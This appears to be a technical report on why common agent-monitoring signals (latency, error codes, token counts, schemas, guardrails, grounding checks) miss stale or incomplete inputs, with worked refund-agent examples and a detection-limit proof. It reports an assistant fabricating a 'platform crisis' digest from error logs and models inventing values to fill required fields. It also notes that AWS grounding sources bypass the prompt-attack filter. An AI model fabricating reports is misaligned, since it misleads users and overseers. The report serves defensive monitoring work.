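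7. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

No detector fired, and all the tests passed. Wu doesn't say exactly how long this incident went unnoticed, but fabrications as a class took hours or days to notice. The most important of the several safeguards Wu added was a single redirection that sent log messages to the error channel, so they could no longer end up among the signals.

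The "platform crisis" involved a bad inference as well as a contaminated input, at least by the standard of a careful person. Such a person, given a list of "Bad JSON" errors and asked to find themes, would probably have asked what had happened to the notes. So Wu is only partly convincing in arguing that the model did what its training had prepared it to do in all the fabrications, and that the system was at fault for giving it polluted text.

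In one of the other two cases, the assistant had saved a system alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model generated a follow-up to the alert, with an instruction to change a security setting. In the other, the model received a list of relevant research papers without a label explaining what it was, and generated a report that the user's project had published a new release. The version number existed only in the project's internal change log.

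### Who noticed

Wu estimates that a person found about 70% of the failures by reading the assistant's output as a user would. The comments that led to these discoveries were simple, such as that a digest looked shallow or that yesterday's analysis hadn't arrived. Wu turned this practice into a weekly half-hour review of the output, with no programming allowed, and it continued to find more failures than the automated checks did.

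The 70% is a rough share with no published count to support it, and Wu concedes that the system may have an unusually attentive operator. A person can also notice that a message never came, which is important because *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) classes 16 of 24 incidents as invisible to a program that only reads the output.

Partway through the June study, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the automated audit, as it stood before each one, could have prevented it. It could have prevented none, although it might have given a partial warning of two. In 12 cases, the cause was something nobody had thought to check. Checks added after the incidents would at least partly block 13 of the 15 from recurring.

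The result of 0 out of 15 shows that the audit had gaps, but not what share of all failures it missed. The study included an incident only if the automated indicators had stayed normal, so a failure that the audit caught in time would not have counted.

The selection affects the other figures too, because it leaves out failures that nobody has discovered, some of which may have gone unnoticed for more than 60 days. Wu and Claude, which helped build the assistant and draft the paper, classified the incidents without independent annotators. The percentages come from one system, one operator and eight weeks of incidents, so they don't estimate how often such failures happen elsewhere. The causal chains are stronger evidence because Wu published a full postmortem of each incident, which others can inspect.

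### When an empty result means "access denied"

In the 60-day failure, a backup to an external disk kept stopping with a permission error. Over several weeks, Wu tested and rejected six explanations, including the disk's format, its ownership settings and a loose connection. The cause was a macOS privacy restriction that blocked scheduled jobs from reading or writing to the disk.

The diagnostic tools made the search longer. The same restriction applied to the programs that list open files, access permissions and disk snapshots, so they returned empty output. The diagnosis software recorded this as normal, and the record didn't show whether a tool had found nothing or had been denied access. The operating system's log eventually showed the cause. Wu then changed the tools to save error messages separately and label denied access explicitly.

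Here the misleading output went to diagnostic software and the people using it, but an agent's tools can fail in the same way. If the shop's order tool lost permission to read past refunds and returned an empty list, the refund agent would conclude that the shop had never refunded the order. The trace would show a quick tool call with no error.

### Breaking the system to test its alarms

Sixty-seven of the assistant's own checks had the same problem. The program that ran them looked for their code in one field, but the code was in a field with a different name. For months, the program ran an empty string in place of each check and recorded a pass.

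Wu discovered this through a method called "sabotage validation". For each new check, Wu deliberately introduces the fault it should catch, confirms that the alarm fires and then removes the fault. One new check did not fail despite the fault, which led Wu to the 67 empty ones. The method also exposed checks that searched the code for a certain phrase and passed because they found it in their own text.

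In a broader exercise, Wu injected 16 faults into the live code, ten copied from known incidents and six aimed at suspected gaps. The checks caught all 16 only after Wu added more to fill gaps revealed by the first attempt. An operator could test input alarms in the same way, for instance by putting an expired policy in a test index or cutting a tool's result in half. Such tests cover only faults someone has thought of, so they would have missed the causes of 12 of the 15 incidents in Wu's audit.

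## What can latency, error codes and token counts detect?

Some input faults set off ordinary alarms when an operator injects them to test an agent, as Wu did. A hanging database, a search that returns nothing or a lost conversation history can change the figures that logging software records by default, but an out-of-date passage usually doesn't.

### Latency

Latency is how long a request, or one step of it, takes. It rises when a server is overloaded, a tool hangs until it times out, or an agent keeps repeating a step. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes five faults in gateways, the software that passes an application's requests on to several model providers. A latency alarm is well suited to detecting faults like one in which a routine health check ran a database query that held up every other request, and timeouts spread through the application.

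Latency monitoring can also catch an input fault. If the order database hangs for 30 seconds before its error message enters the refund agent's context, the delay stands out against the usual 1.8 seconds.

But reading an old index takes as long as reading a new one, and skipping a lookup makes the agent faster. In the refund trace, the order lookup and the model call that follows it take 1.0 of the 1.8 seconds. An agent that approved the refund without checking the purchase date would finish in about 0.8 seconds, and a chart of average latency would show an improvement.

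Harmless changes also affect latency. Long answers take more time than short ones, and a provider may respond more slowly at busy times of day. The operator has to set the alert threshold high enough to allow for this variation, so a small delay caused by a real fault will often go undetected.

### Error codes

Most of an agent's tools communicate over HTTP, the web's protocol, and every HTTP reply carries a status code. The code 200 means success, codes in the 400s mean the server rejected the request, and codes in the 500s mean the server failed. An alarm on the error codes catches expired passwords, crashed services and exceeded usage limits, any of which can leave an agent without something it needs.

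*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) separates signalled failures, such as a timeout or an HTTP error, from unsignalled ones, where the status indicates success but the content is empty, cut short or corrupted. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) gives an example of an unsignalled failure, a reply with the status "200 OK" and the text "Service under maintenance".

Other unsignalled failures are harder to spot. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sent four almost identical searches to a commercial service that finds people by job and company size. All four returned status code 200 with no error message.

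| Seniority requested | Company size requested | Results |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | None | 160,884 |

The service uses the term "vp" and writes a company-size range with a comma. When the search used "vice_president", the service returned nothing, as if companies of that size had no vice presidents. When the range contained a hyphen, the service ignored it and returned 160,884 people, the same number as a search with no size limit. An agent might question the empty result, but it has little reason to question the larger one because the records look plausible.

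Li and colleagues then sent 219 altered calls to services from 27 vendors. All 111 incorrect calls produced an error when the tool's published description stated the rule in a form that software can check, such as a list of permitted values. When the rule appeared only in a sentence written for human readers, 44 of 61 failed without producing an error. What an error-code alarm can catch therefore depends partly on how the tool's developers wrote its description. All the calls went through one intermediary, Monid, which checks requests before passing them on, so the split may be less clean for tools that an agent calls directly. At least two of the paper's authors work at Monid.

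A tool call can also succeed but return only partial results. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of 15 scientific tools, traced many failures to services that worked but offered limited fields, filters or pages of results. A successful call can also return outdated results. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes "delayed visibility", in which a system has made a change but a query shortly afterwards still returns the old state. If the shop's database had this delay, the refund agent could pay a customer, check the order a moment later, find no refund and pay again, and both payment calls would succeed.

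When an error does appear, it can suggest the wrong cause. *Failure Atlas* describes a fault in a proxy, a program that relays messages between an application and a model. The proxy gave the same number to several tool calls that the model had made at once, so the receiving software joined their contents into one broken string and saved it in the conversation history. The error appeared only on the next turn, and developers looked for a network problem. Li and colleagues found a vendor that returned code 400, which normally means that the request itself was wrong, when it received too many requests.

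### A proxy that lost turns of a conversation

Pandey and Singh found another of their five faults while testing whether conversations survive a switch to a backup model provider. Their proxy kept all conversation histories in one shared store. It read a history, added the new message, waited for the model and wrote the result back. While it waited, other requests changed the same store, and whichever request finished last overwrote what the others had written. Some turns vanished, and the backup model received fragments of other conversations.

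When five conversations ran at once, almost all kept their continuity. With 100, the share fell to about 28%, yet every request returned HTTP status 200, and latency, error rates and server health looked normal. The researchers noticed the drop only because their benchmark scored whether answers were consistent with the earlier conversation.

This leads them to warn more generally that a proxy could drop an important message from the user and return a well-formed but invented answer, which the monitoring system would count as a success. Suppose a customer tells the refund agent, "I've already had the money back for one of these." If the proxy loses that message, the agent may refund both items.

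A retry storm in the same tests triggered every alarm. After the simulated provider failed briefly, 100 agents retried at the same fixed interval, and their synchronised requests kept exceeding the rate limit. A quarter of the requests failed permanently.

The lost turns are good evidence that an input fault can leave latency and error rates unchanged, but they don't show how common this is. The bug was in the researchers' own test software, which ran against a simulated provider, and both work for Metriqual, a company in the industry. They don't list token counts among the measures that stayed normal. A conversation that loses a turn gets shorter, so checking its length might have caught some of the losses.

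### Input tokens

The input token count is the only one of these signals that comes directly from the context, and it can reveal a large omission. The refund agent's first model call normally has 3,900 input tokens. If the policy passages make up 1,500 of them and the search returns nothing, the count falls to 2,400. Since the instructions and tool descriptions are the same every time, an alarm for first calls below 3,000 tokens would catch most empty searches. It would miss an empty search if a very long customer complaint kept the count above 3,000.

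Lost history is easier to detect by comparing token counts across calls in the same conversation. If the software resends the full history, the count should rise at each turn, so a sudden fall means that text has been removed. It may have been removed deliberately, by compaction or by clearing old tool results, so the operator needs a record of those events to tell them from a fault.

A token count doesn't measure what the tokens mean. Replacing "14 days" with "30 days" changes the count little or not at all. If an agent gets only the first page of a customer's orders, the length is still plausible, because some customers have only one page.

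Token totals for a whole run are much noisier than counts for a single call. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt 500 coding problems four times each. On the same problem with the same model, the most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and could use up to 30 times as many.

In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) tested whether missing information changes what an agent spends. He ran Kimi K3 2,700 times on five coding tasks, with descriptions that ranged from a full specification to a short statement of what the user needed. The short statement raised spending by 29.7% on average, and by 115% on the most affected task. However, runs of an identical prompt already varied by a typical factor of 1.34, so the average increase was smaller than one standard deviation of the ordinary variation.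 Removing any one of five minor sections reduced spending by 2.4% to 5.4%.

The increase also would not have reliably indicated errors. Kimi K3 solved about as many tasks with the short descriptions as with the full ones, presumably because it could work out the missing details from the code. The refund agent has no second source from which to work out the 14-day rule.

### Cache reads and finish reasons

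Providers that cache prompts report how many input tokens they read from the cache, and a fall in this count suggests that something near the start of the prompt has changed. The change could be an edited instruction, a different tool description or, as in the Claude Code bug, missing reasoning. The count also falls after a pause long enough for the cache to expire, so operators should compare requests sent close together.

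The cache-read count is misleading for stale inputs because it drops when someone corrects them. If the shop keeps its refund policy in the standing instructions, replacing the old 30-day rule with the 14-day rule causes a cache miss, while leaving the old rule in place keeps the count high.

A finish reason of "length" marks an answer that reached its token limit. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026), 971 trials with two OpenAI models returned no visible text because the models used all 2,048 allowed tokens on reasoning before they began to answer. The researchers repeated those trials with a limit of 16,384. An alarm on "length" is an easy way to find such cases, but it would miss other blank answers, such as the 44 empty replies reported in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), which had not reached their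 token limit.

The finish reason records only how the answer ended. If software cuts a refund policy in half before sending it to the model, the model still finishes its answer normally. The log then contains "stop", just as it would if the model had received the whole policy.

### Loop and cost alarms

Operators can combine these signals to find stuck agents. In a 2026 post for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, engineers who run agents in production recommend an alert when a session costs several times the agent's recent average. They also block identical consecutive tool calls and cap the number of steps, because a fast loop can use up a budget before anyone reads an alert.

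Some input faults cause loops. An agent that keeps getting an empty result may repeat the search, and Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive runs contained many repeated views and edits of the same files. But an agent can also finish early when its input is incomplete. The shopping agent in *LOCA-bench* that stopped after the first 100 products made fewer calls than one that fetched the whole list. An alert only for high cost would not catch this, so operators should also look at unusually cheap sessions.

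Another weakness of a rolling average is that it adapts to persistent faults. If a search tool starts returning half its results and nobody fixes it, the lower token counts become the baseline within days or weeks.

Cost is also a weak measure of what the agent read. In Smékal's runs, output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the spending, while uncached input accounted for 13.4%. The split depends on the provider's prices, but with a similar split, a missing policy passage would hardly change the bill.

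Machine-learning detectors can do better than fixed thresholds on some failures. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained several detectors on features of agent traces, including tokens, latency and the number of steps. The best one correctly classified 98% of traces from a stock-market assistant. The number of steps and tools mattered most, and latency mattered less.

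That result provides little evidence about detecting input faults. The researchers labelled a trace as faulty if it contained a loop, an error status or a departure from the expected path, and they counted any repeated call to an agent or tool as a loop. A detector that receives the number of tool calls can find such loops almost by definition. The same paper lists missing details and lost context among the silent failures of agents, but its labels don't cover them. The detector missed 13 of 438 faulty traces, and these tended to be short runs with ordinary metrics. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) explains that such cases are difficult because an omission looks like ordinary text and tool use, so it barely changes the structure of a run.

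### Does a long answer mean that information is missing?

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, may produce a more direct signal. If such a model writes more when it lacks a necessary fact, operators could use output token counts, which they already log, as a warning.

In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on four sets of unanswerable questions. They wrote 50 formulas with undefined variables, attached the wrong question to 300 simple arithmetic stories, and removed a necessary fact from 582 school-level and 58 competition-level mathematics problems. Where an intact version of a problem existed, they compared the lengths of the responses to the two versions. On the school-level problems, reasoning models wrote roughly two to four times as much when a fact was missing, whereas ordinary models wrote about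 the same amount or less.

Later work found a smaller and less stable effect. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured two open reasoning models on a broader mixture of questions, including medical ones. They also tried telling the models to check whether they had enough information before solving a problem, and training them to do so. The table gives average response lengths in tokens.

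| Study | Model | Information missing | Information complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | DeepSeek R1 | 3,246 | 1,226 |
| Fan and colleagues | OpenAI o1 | 838 | 348 |
| Fan and colleagues | GPT-4o, not a reasoning model | 202 | 212 |
| Gu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 2,606 | 1,687 |
| Gu and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 2,839 | 2,659 |
| Gu and colleagues | The same Qwen3 model, told to check first | 960 | 1,440 |
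| Gu and colleagues | The same Qwen3 model, trained to judge first | 343 | 810 |

Missing information made the unmodified Qwen3 model's answers only 7% longer. When the model was told to check for missing information first, incomplete requests produced shorter answers than complete ones, because the model could stop as soon as it found the gap. An alarm for long answers would then fire mostly on complete requests. A developer could cause this reversal by adding one sensible sentence to the instructions, without changing the alarm.

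*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models from six families and estimated only an 85% probability that the models wrote more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. People who attempted a sample of the same questions spent about the same time on both kinds.

Token counts are an unreliable sign of a missing fact, largely because they also rise with a problem's difficulty. In Fan and colleagues' data, DeepSeek R1 averaged 3,246 tokens on school-level problems with a missing fact and 3,200 on competition problems with nothing missing. A threshold that caught the first group would also flag about as many of the second.

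Length has worked better as a sign that an answer is wrong for any reason, but it doesn't transfer well between tasks. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often length correctly ranks a randomly chosen right answer against a wrong one, where guessing would score 50%. Length scored 76% to 97% on open-ended mathematics and 52% to 80% on multiple-choice questions, and it lost more than any other signal in the study when moved to a new kind of task. *U-Space* (2026) also found length informative on average, but the lengths of right and wrong answers overlapped too much to judge a single request.

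Reasoning token counts also vary widely between current models, and some logs omit them. The study of chatbot replies mentioned above recorded a median of 48 reasoning tokens per reply for Claude Sonnet 5, 275 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 1,187 for Kimi K3, counting only replies with some reasoning. Upgrading from one Sonnet model to the next would make a fixed threshold useless. In *AI4Fire* (2026), the Claude models reported zero reasoning tokens, which doesn't prove that they did no reasoning, and Amazon's Bedrock service reported no count for open models.

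On this evidence, answer length shouldn't trigger alarms on individual requests to 2026 models. An operator could still track it for one model on one routine task and investigate any lasting change. The length comparisons by Gu, Tsvilodub and their colleagues used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the effect on the leading models of late 2026 could be larger, smaller or reversed.

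The questions in these experiments were also visibly incomplete, such as a sum with a number missing, but stale and truncated inputs often look complete. The refund agent had a policy, a purchase date and a request that together gave a clear answer, so it had no cause to reason for longer than usual.

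## What can format checks and guardrails detect?

Format checks and guardrails examine the agent's answer, while latency, error codes and token counts only describe how the request ran. A format check tests whether the answer has the layout that other software expects, and a guardrail tests whether it breaks a rule. A grounding check is a guardrail that compares the answer with the text supplied to the model, so it comes closer to checking the agent's inputs than the other common signals do.

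### How a format check works

The refund agent's answer goes to payment software, which needs the same fields every time, so the developer lists them in a schema. The schema might require an order number, a decision of "approve" or "refuse", an amount of at least zero, and a written reason.

Software can enforce a schema after the model has finished by parsing the answer and rejecting it if a field is missing or has the wrong type. It can also enforce the schema while the model is writing, through constrained decoding, which OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains. The model writes one token at a time, and before each one the provider's software works out which tokens the schema allows and sets the probability of all others to zero. After the label "amount", for example, the model can write a number but not a word. In OpenAI's tests with complex schemas, a version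 of GPT-4o matched the schema 93% of the time through training alone and 100% with constrained decoding.

On 5 November the refund agent might return the order number, "approve", 40 and "The purchase is within the 30-day return period". Every field is present and has the right type, so the answer passes the format check. The schema doesn't specify the actual return period, so the check can't detect whether 30 days is wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can still make mistakes in the values, and Google's *Structured outputs* tells developers to prepare for "schema-compliant but semantically incorrect outputs".

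A format alarm is still useful for catching answers that the payment software couldn't read. With constrained decoding, though, these are mostly refusals and answers cut off at the token limit, so the alarm will rarely fire, whether or not the inputs are sound.

### Required fields and missing inputs

A strict schema can hide a missing input. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, says developers must mark every field as required. It also warns that the model will always try to fit the schema, which can lead it to invent values when the input is unrelated to the fields.

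Suppose the refund schema requires a purchase date, but the order lookup has failed. The model may make up a date to fill the field, whereas in free text it could have written that the date was unavailable. The made-up date then allows the answer to pass the format check.

Developers can avoid this by allowing a field to contain "null", an explicit empty value. The shop could then count the empty purchase dates, and a sudden rise would point to a fault in the order tool. This simple change makes some missing inputs visible, but only if the model leaves the field empty instead of guessing. It doesn't reveal stale inputs, because an outdated rule still gives the model a value to write.

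### Valid answers with wrong content

Several recent studies have measured how often a correctly formatted answer is wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) tested 21 models by giving them a question, a schema and a text that contained the information needed for the answer. On 5,000 ordinary text records, the median model met the schema 97.5% of the time, but the best model filled in 83.0% of the values correctly. The best score was 67.2% on text from scanned documents and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. In one transcript, the target age for a product was 15 to 35, and a model returned "25 to 35".

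The scoring was strict enough to count "USA" as wrong when the expected value was "United States". The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning where they could, so the scores may be lower than in normal use. One of the models compared is from the researchers' own company.

The gap also appears in tool calls. *Agent Seer* (2026) sorted 360 records with faulty tool-call arguments by their main problem. The main problem was a wrong value in 223 records, a wrong format in 35 and a wrong type in 31.

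In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested what happens when a developer enforces a schema instead of just asking for JSON in the instructions. The models were small enough to run on a phone or laptop. The first test used three models on five types of simple task, and the second used one model to book meetings.

| Test | Asked for JSON: valid format | Asked for JSON: correct | Schema enforced: valid format | Schema enforced: correct |
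|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks | 61.5% | 19.7% | 100% | 11.0% |
| Meeting bookings | 100% | 91.5% | 100% | 48.0% |

In the first test, a chart of valid answers would have shown a large improvement while the share of correct answers nearly halved. In the second, the chart would have shown no change, because almost all the new booking errors were wrong durations that a calendar would accept, such as 180 minutes for a meeting that should have lasted 30.

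Enforcing a schema doesn't always make answers worse. Chavan (2026) found in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* that it raised one small model's content accuracy from 77.1% to as much as 98.6%. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), it left accuracy unchanged (0.0 percentage points) for two models that already wrote valid tool calls. But Chavan also found errors that no schema prevented. One model had to search the web and then send an email, but it only searched. Its answer passed because the schema required at least one action. Another model wrote the email, but the body was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

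The study closest to the refund agent's work is Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, which ran GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper model, on five kinds of business task. Automatic scoring then flagged many of the answers that had passed the format check:

| Task | Answers with valid format | Flagged for content | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data from invoices and complaints | 1,194 | 642 | 54% |
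| Answering questions about a policy | 609 | 370 | 61% |
| Deciding how to handle a support request | 551 | 175 | 32% |
| Writing database queries | 600 | 94 | 16% |
| Summarising reports | 737 | 9 | 1% |

A flag means the answer scored below 0.99 out of 1, so some flagged answers had only small discrepancies. Nobody had yet confirmed the errors by hand. The rates still vary so much between tasks that a valid format is weak evidence that the content is right.

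The models in all these studies had sound source material, so their mistakes were bad inferences, whereas the refund agent's came from its inputs.

Developers can also add their own rules to the format check. A few lines of code that reject any approval more than 14 days after purchase would have stopped the refund. But someone would have had to add the new limit to that code by 1 November, and the shop had already failed to update its index.

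### What content guardrails test for

Most guardrails look for text that an operator doesn't want the agent to receive or produce. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety* lists violence, hate, sexual content, self-harm and categories that operators define. It also covers jailbreaks, in which users try to talk a model out of its rules, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a document. Amazon's AI service, Bedrock, has similar filters and others for banned words, forbidden topics and sensitive information such as personal data.

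An answer that approves a refund breaks none of these rules, whichever policy the agent read. Most other wrong answers caused by input faults don't break them either. A few contaminated inputs might set off a filter. For example, if a proxy mixes up conversations, as Pandey and Singh's did, a personal-data filter could fire when another customer's address appears in an answer. But a database timeout message contains nothing that these filters look for.

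Changes in the number of guardrail hits are also hard to interpret. A rise may come from an attack, a stricter setting or a harmless change in what customers ask about. For example, a shop that starts selling kitchen knives may see more hits for violence. A fall may mean that users are behaving better or that the filter is receiving less text.

Adding a grounding check to AWS's guardrails can produce such a fall. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, if an operator marks text as the source or the user's question for that check, the text skips all the other filters, including the one for prompt attacks, unless the operator also marks it for them. If the shop added a grounding check, it could see fewer prompt attacks in its log only because customers' questions and retrieved passages no longer go through the prompt-attack filter.

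### How a grounding check works

AWS's grounding check needs a source text, a question and the model's answer. It scores the answer separately for grounding (how well the source supports it) and relevance to the question. In AWS's example, the source gives London as the capital of the UK and Tokyo as the capital of Japan, and the user asks for the capital of Japan. "The capital of Japan is London" gets a low grounding score. "The capital of UK is London" is grounded but gets a low relevance score.

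The operator sets a minimum for each score, from 0 to 0.99. With a minimum of 0.7, the guardrail blocks any answer that scores lower, or only reports it if the operator prefers. A higher minimum blocks more unsupported answers but probably more good ones too.

AWS offers two versions of the check. The default, Classic, lowers the grounding score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences. Standard is meant to handle answers that contain reasoning. Classic might mark the refund agent down for working out that 20 days is within a 30-day limit, but it would have done the same in October, when the policy was correct.

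The check also accepts at most 100,000 characters for the source and 5,000 for the answer. At roughly four characters per token, the source can hold about 25,000 tokens, a fortieth of a million-token context window. If an agent has read more than that, the operator must choose which text to check the answer against.

Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a similar product. Its fast mode labels an answer as grounded or ungrounded, and a slower mode explains what lacks support. An optional feature rewrites unsupported parts to agree with the source. The technology news site The Decoder reported at launch that Microsoft promised better agreement with source documents but not perfect accuracy.

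### Which input faults a grounding check can catch

Both products check the answer against text the operator supplies, and neither tests whether that text is current or complete. The table lists predicted results for four cases, based on the companies' descriptions, not measurements.

| Source text | Answer | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The outdated 30-day refund policy | Approves the refund because 20 days is within the limit | Passes, although the answer is wrong |
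| A 2020 legal memo that relies on the *Chevron* doctrine | Says that the Supreme Court has since overruled *Chevron* | Flagged, although the answer is right |
| A passage about delivery times, with nothing on refunds | Approves the refund because shops usually allow 30 days | Flagged |
| The first page of refund records, without the earlier refund | Approves the refund because it finds no earlier one | Probably passes, although the answer is wrong |

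The first case is the original refund error, in which the model followed an outdated passage. A grounding check tests only whether the answer agrees with the passage, so an answer that follows an outdated passage is likely to pass.

In the second case, the model learned about the court's decision in training and corrects the old memo. AWS counts any new information in an answer as ungrounded, so the guardrail may block the correction. An operator who lowers the minimum score to allow such answers will also let through more invented claims.

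Microsoft's rewriting feature could replace a correct answer with an outdated one. In an example from its documentation, a customer asks for the current interest rate and the model answers 5%. The source reads, "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%," so the feature changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%." If the rate has risen to 5% since July 2024, the correction introduces an error. It also leaves out the date, which was the customer's only clue that the figure might be old. Microsoft advises operators to keep their sources accurate and up to date, which leaves operators responsible for preventing this.

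Grounding checks are most useful in the third case, where the passage the agent needed is missing and the model makes a guess that the source doesn't support. If a broken search starts returning irrelevant passages, average grounding scores should fall, and the operator can investigate. A grounding check might also have caught the "platform crisis" report that Wu's assistant wrote from a list of error messages, since those messages contained nothing about a crisis at Hugging Face. A search that returns nothing needs separate handling, because AWS's check requires a source text.

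A missing item is much harder to catch when the remaining text seems to support the answer, as in the fourth case, because the check receives no more of the refund records than the agent did.

The result is less predictable if the source contains both the old and the new policy. AWS's check evaluates all the source texts together, so one passage supports an answer that cites 30 days and another contradicts it. The documentation doesn't explain how this affects the score.

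An operator can avoid some of these limits by checking the answer against a text other than the one the agent read. AWS lets operators run the check separately from the model and supply their own source. If the shop supplied its live policy page, the 30-day answer would conflict with the 14-day rule and should get a low score. But a shop that can reliably fetch the live page could also give it to the agent.

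### How accurate are grounding checks?

Even an error-free grounding check would pass the outdated refund policy. Real checks also make errors at the task they are designed for. Neither AWS's nor Microsoft's documentation gives an accuracy figure, so the available evidence comes from tests of other checkers.

*HalluGuard* (2025) reports results on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of datasets in which people judged whether a document supports a claim. Scores are given as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker passes and the share of unsupported claims it catches, so guessing would score 50%. MiniCheck-7B, a model built for this task, averaged 77.4%, and the general-purpose model Qwen3-32B averaged 77.6%. MiniCheck's scores on individual datasets ranged from 59.2% to 88.0%. Newer models may do better.

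At that level, false alarms can outnumber real ones. Suppose a checker catches 77% of unsupported answers and wrongly flags 23% of supported ones. If 200 out of 10,000 answers are unsupported, it will catch 154 of them and also flag 2,254 supported answers.

Checkers also do worse on realistic errors than on artificial ones. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared five detectors using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector finds most errors and raises few false alarms. All five scored above 0.8 on HaluEval, a benchmark in which a model wrote false answers on request, but below 0.7 on errors that models made on their own when answering from retrieved text. In one of the datasets, F1 was 0.09 to 0.23 lower when the source was longer than 5,000 characters. The refund agent's policy passages alone are 1,500 tokens, or about 6,000 characters.

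A checker's accuracy also depends on how it uses a model. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) had a model read the source, question and answer, then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state to tell supported answers from unsupported ones. With each of four models, the classifier scored at least 16.6 points higher than the model did when asked directly, on a scale where guessing scores 50.

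False alarms do more damage when software acts on them automatically. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested a system that finds unsupported claims and removes or rewrites them. The system edited 83.5% of the answers the benchmark had marked as error-free. Only about 40% of what its verifier flagged matched the benchmark's marked errors.

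## When can no alarm built on the common signals work?

Operators can improve most of the alarms described so far with better software or more careful thresholds, but an alarm can only respond to what the log contains. Suppose the refund agent leaves the same kinds of log entries, in the same proportions, whether it reads the current policy or an outdated one. An alarm that fires on 1% of requests handled under the current policy will then fire on 1% of those handled under the outdated one, which is no better than picking requests at random. If the entries differ slightly, an alarm can do slightly better, but the size of the difference limits how much better, whatever method the alarm uses.

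### The limit and its proof

Let P₀ be the probability distribution of the logged signals for a request with sound inputs, and P₁ the distribution for a request with faulty inputs. Each distribution covers all the signals together, so one possible outcome is a latency of 1.8 seconds, no error, 8,000 input tokens, a valid format and no guardrail hits. The total variation distance between P₀ and P₁, or TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outcomes:

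TV = the maximum, over all sets of outcomes A, of |P₁(A) − P₀(A)|

TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

Now take any alarm, and let A be the set of outcomes on which it fires. Its detection rate is P₁(A) and its false-alarm rate is P₀(A). Therefore:

detection rate − false-alarm rate = P₁(A) − P₀(A) ≤ TV

The inequality holds because TV is the largest such difference over all sets. Some alarms are random, such as a language model whose output can vary on the same log. Such an alarm in effect uses a randomly chosen set each time, so its difference is an average of differences that are each at most TV.

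If P₀ and P₁ are identical, TV is 0 and the detection rate can't exceed the false-alarm rate. Calculating ratios or training a neural network on the same signals doesn't help, because processing data never makes two distributions easier to tell apart. Dong, Roth and Su (2019) prove this in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*. The paper is about whether published statistics reveal that a particular person's record is in a dataset, but the same mathematics applies to alarms.

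### A lost passage in the token count

Suppose the refund agent's input token counts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 8,000 and a standard deviation of 1,500, and a fault removes a 600-token passage from the context. The mean falls to 7,400 and the spread stays the same. The shift, μ, is 600 / 1,500 = 0.4 standard deviations.

For two normal distributions with the same spread, TV = 2Φ(μ/2) − 1, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Here that gives about 0.16. An alarm reaches this limit if it fires on every request below 7,700 tokens, halfway between the two means. It catches 58% of the affected requests but also flags 42% of the sound ones, so it would be useless in practice. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) applies the same mathematics to detectors of AI-written text and shows that if both kinds of case are equally common, the lowest possible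 error rate is (1 − TV)/2. In this example that is 42%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

An operator who wants a 1% false-alarm rate has to lower the threshold to about 4,510 tokens. For normal distributions, Dong and colleagues give the best possible detection rate at a false-alarm rate α as Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + μ). With α = 0.01 and μ = 0.4, this is Φ(−2.33 + 0.40), or about 2.7%. The alarm would miss more than 97% of affected requests, and no other alarm based on a single token count could do better at the same false-alarm rate.

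If the fault affects every request, the operator can average the token counts of many requests. The average of 100 independent requests has a standard deviation of 150 tokens, so a fall of 600 is four standard deviations. An alarm on averages below about 7,650 tokens would detect the fault 95% of the time, still with a 1% false-alarm rate.

The fault is much harder to detect if it affects only some requests, such as when the lost passage covers a single type of product. If 5% of requests lose 600 tokens, the average across all requests falls by 30. The operator then needs about 40,000 requests to get the same 95%.

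| Share of requests affected | Requests averaged | Fall in the average (tokens) | Standard deviation of the average (tokens) | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 600 | 1,500 | 2.7% |
| All | 10 | 600 | 474 | 14% |
| All | 100 | 600 | 150 | 95% |
| 5% | 100 | 30 | 150 | 1.7% |
| 5% | 40,000 | 30 | 7.5 | 95% |

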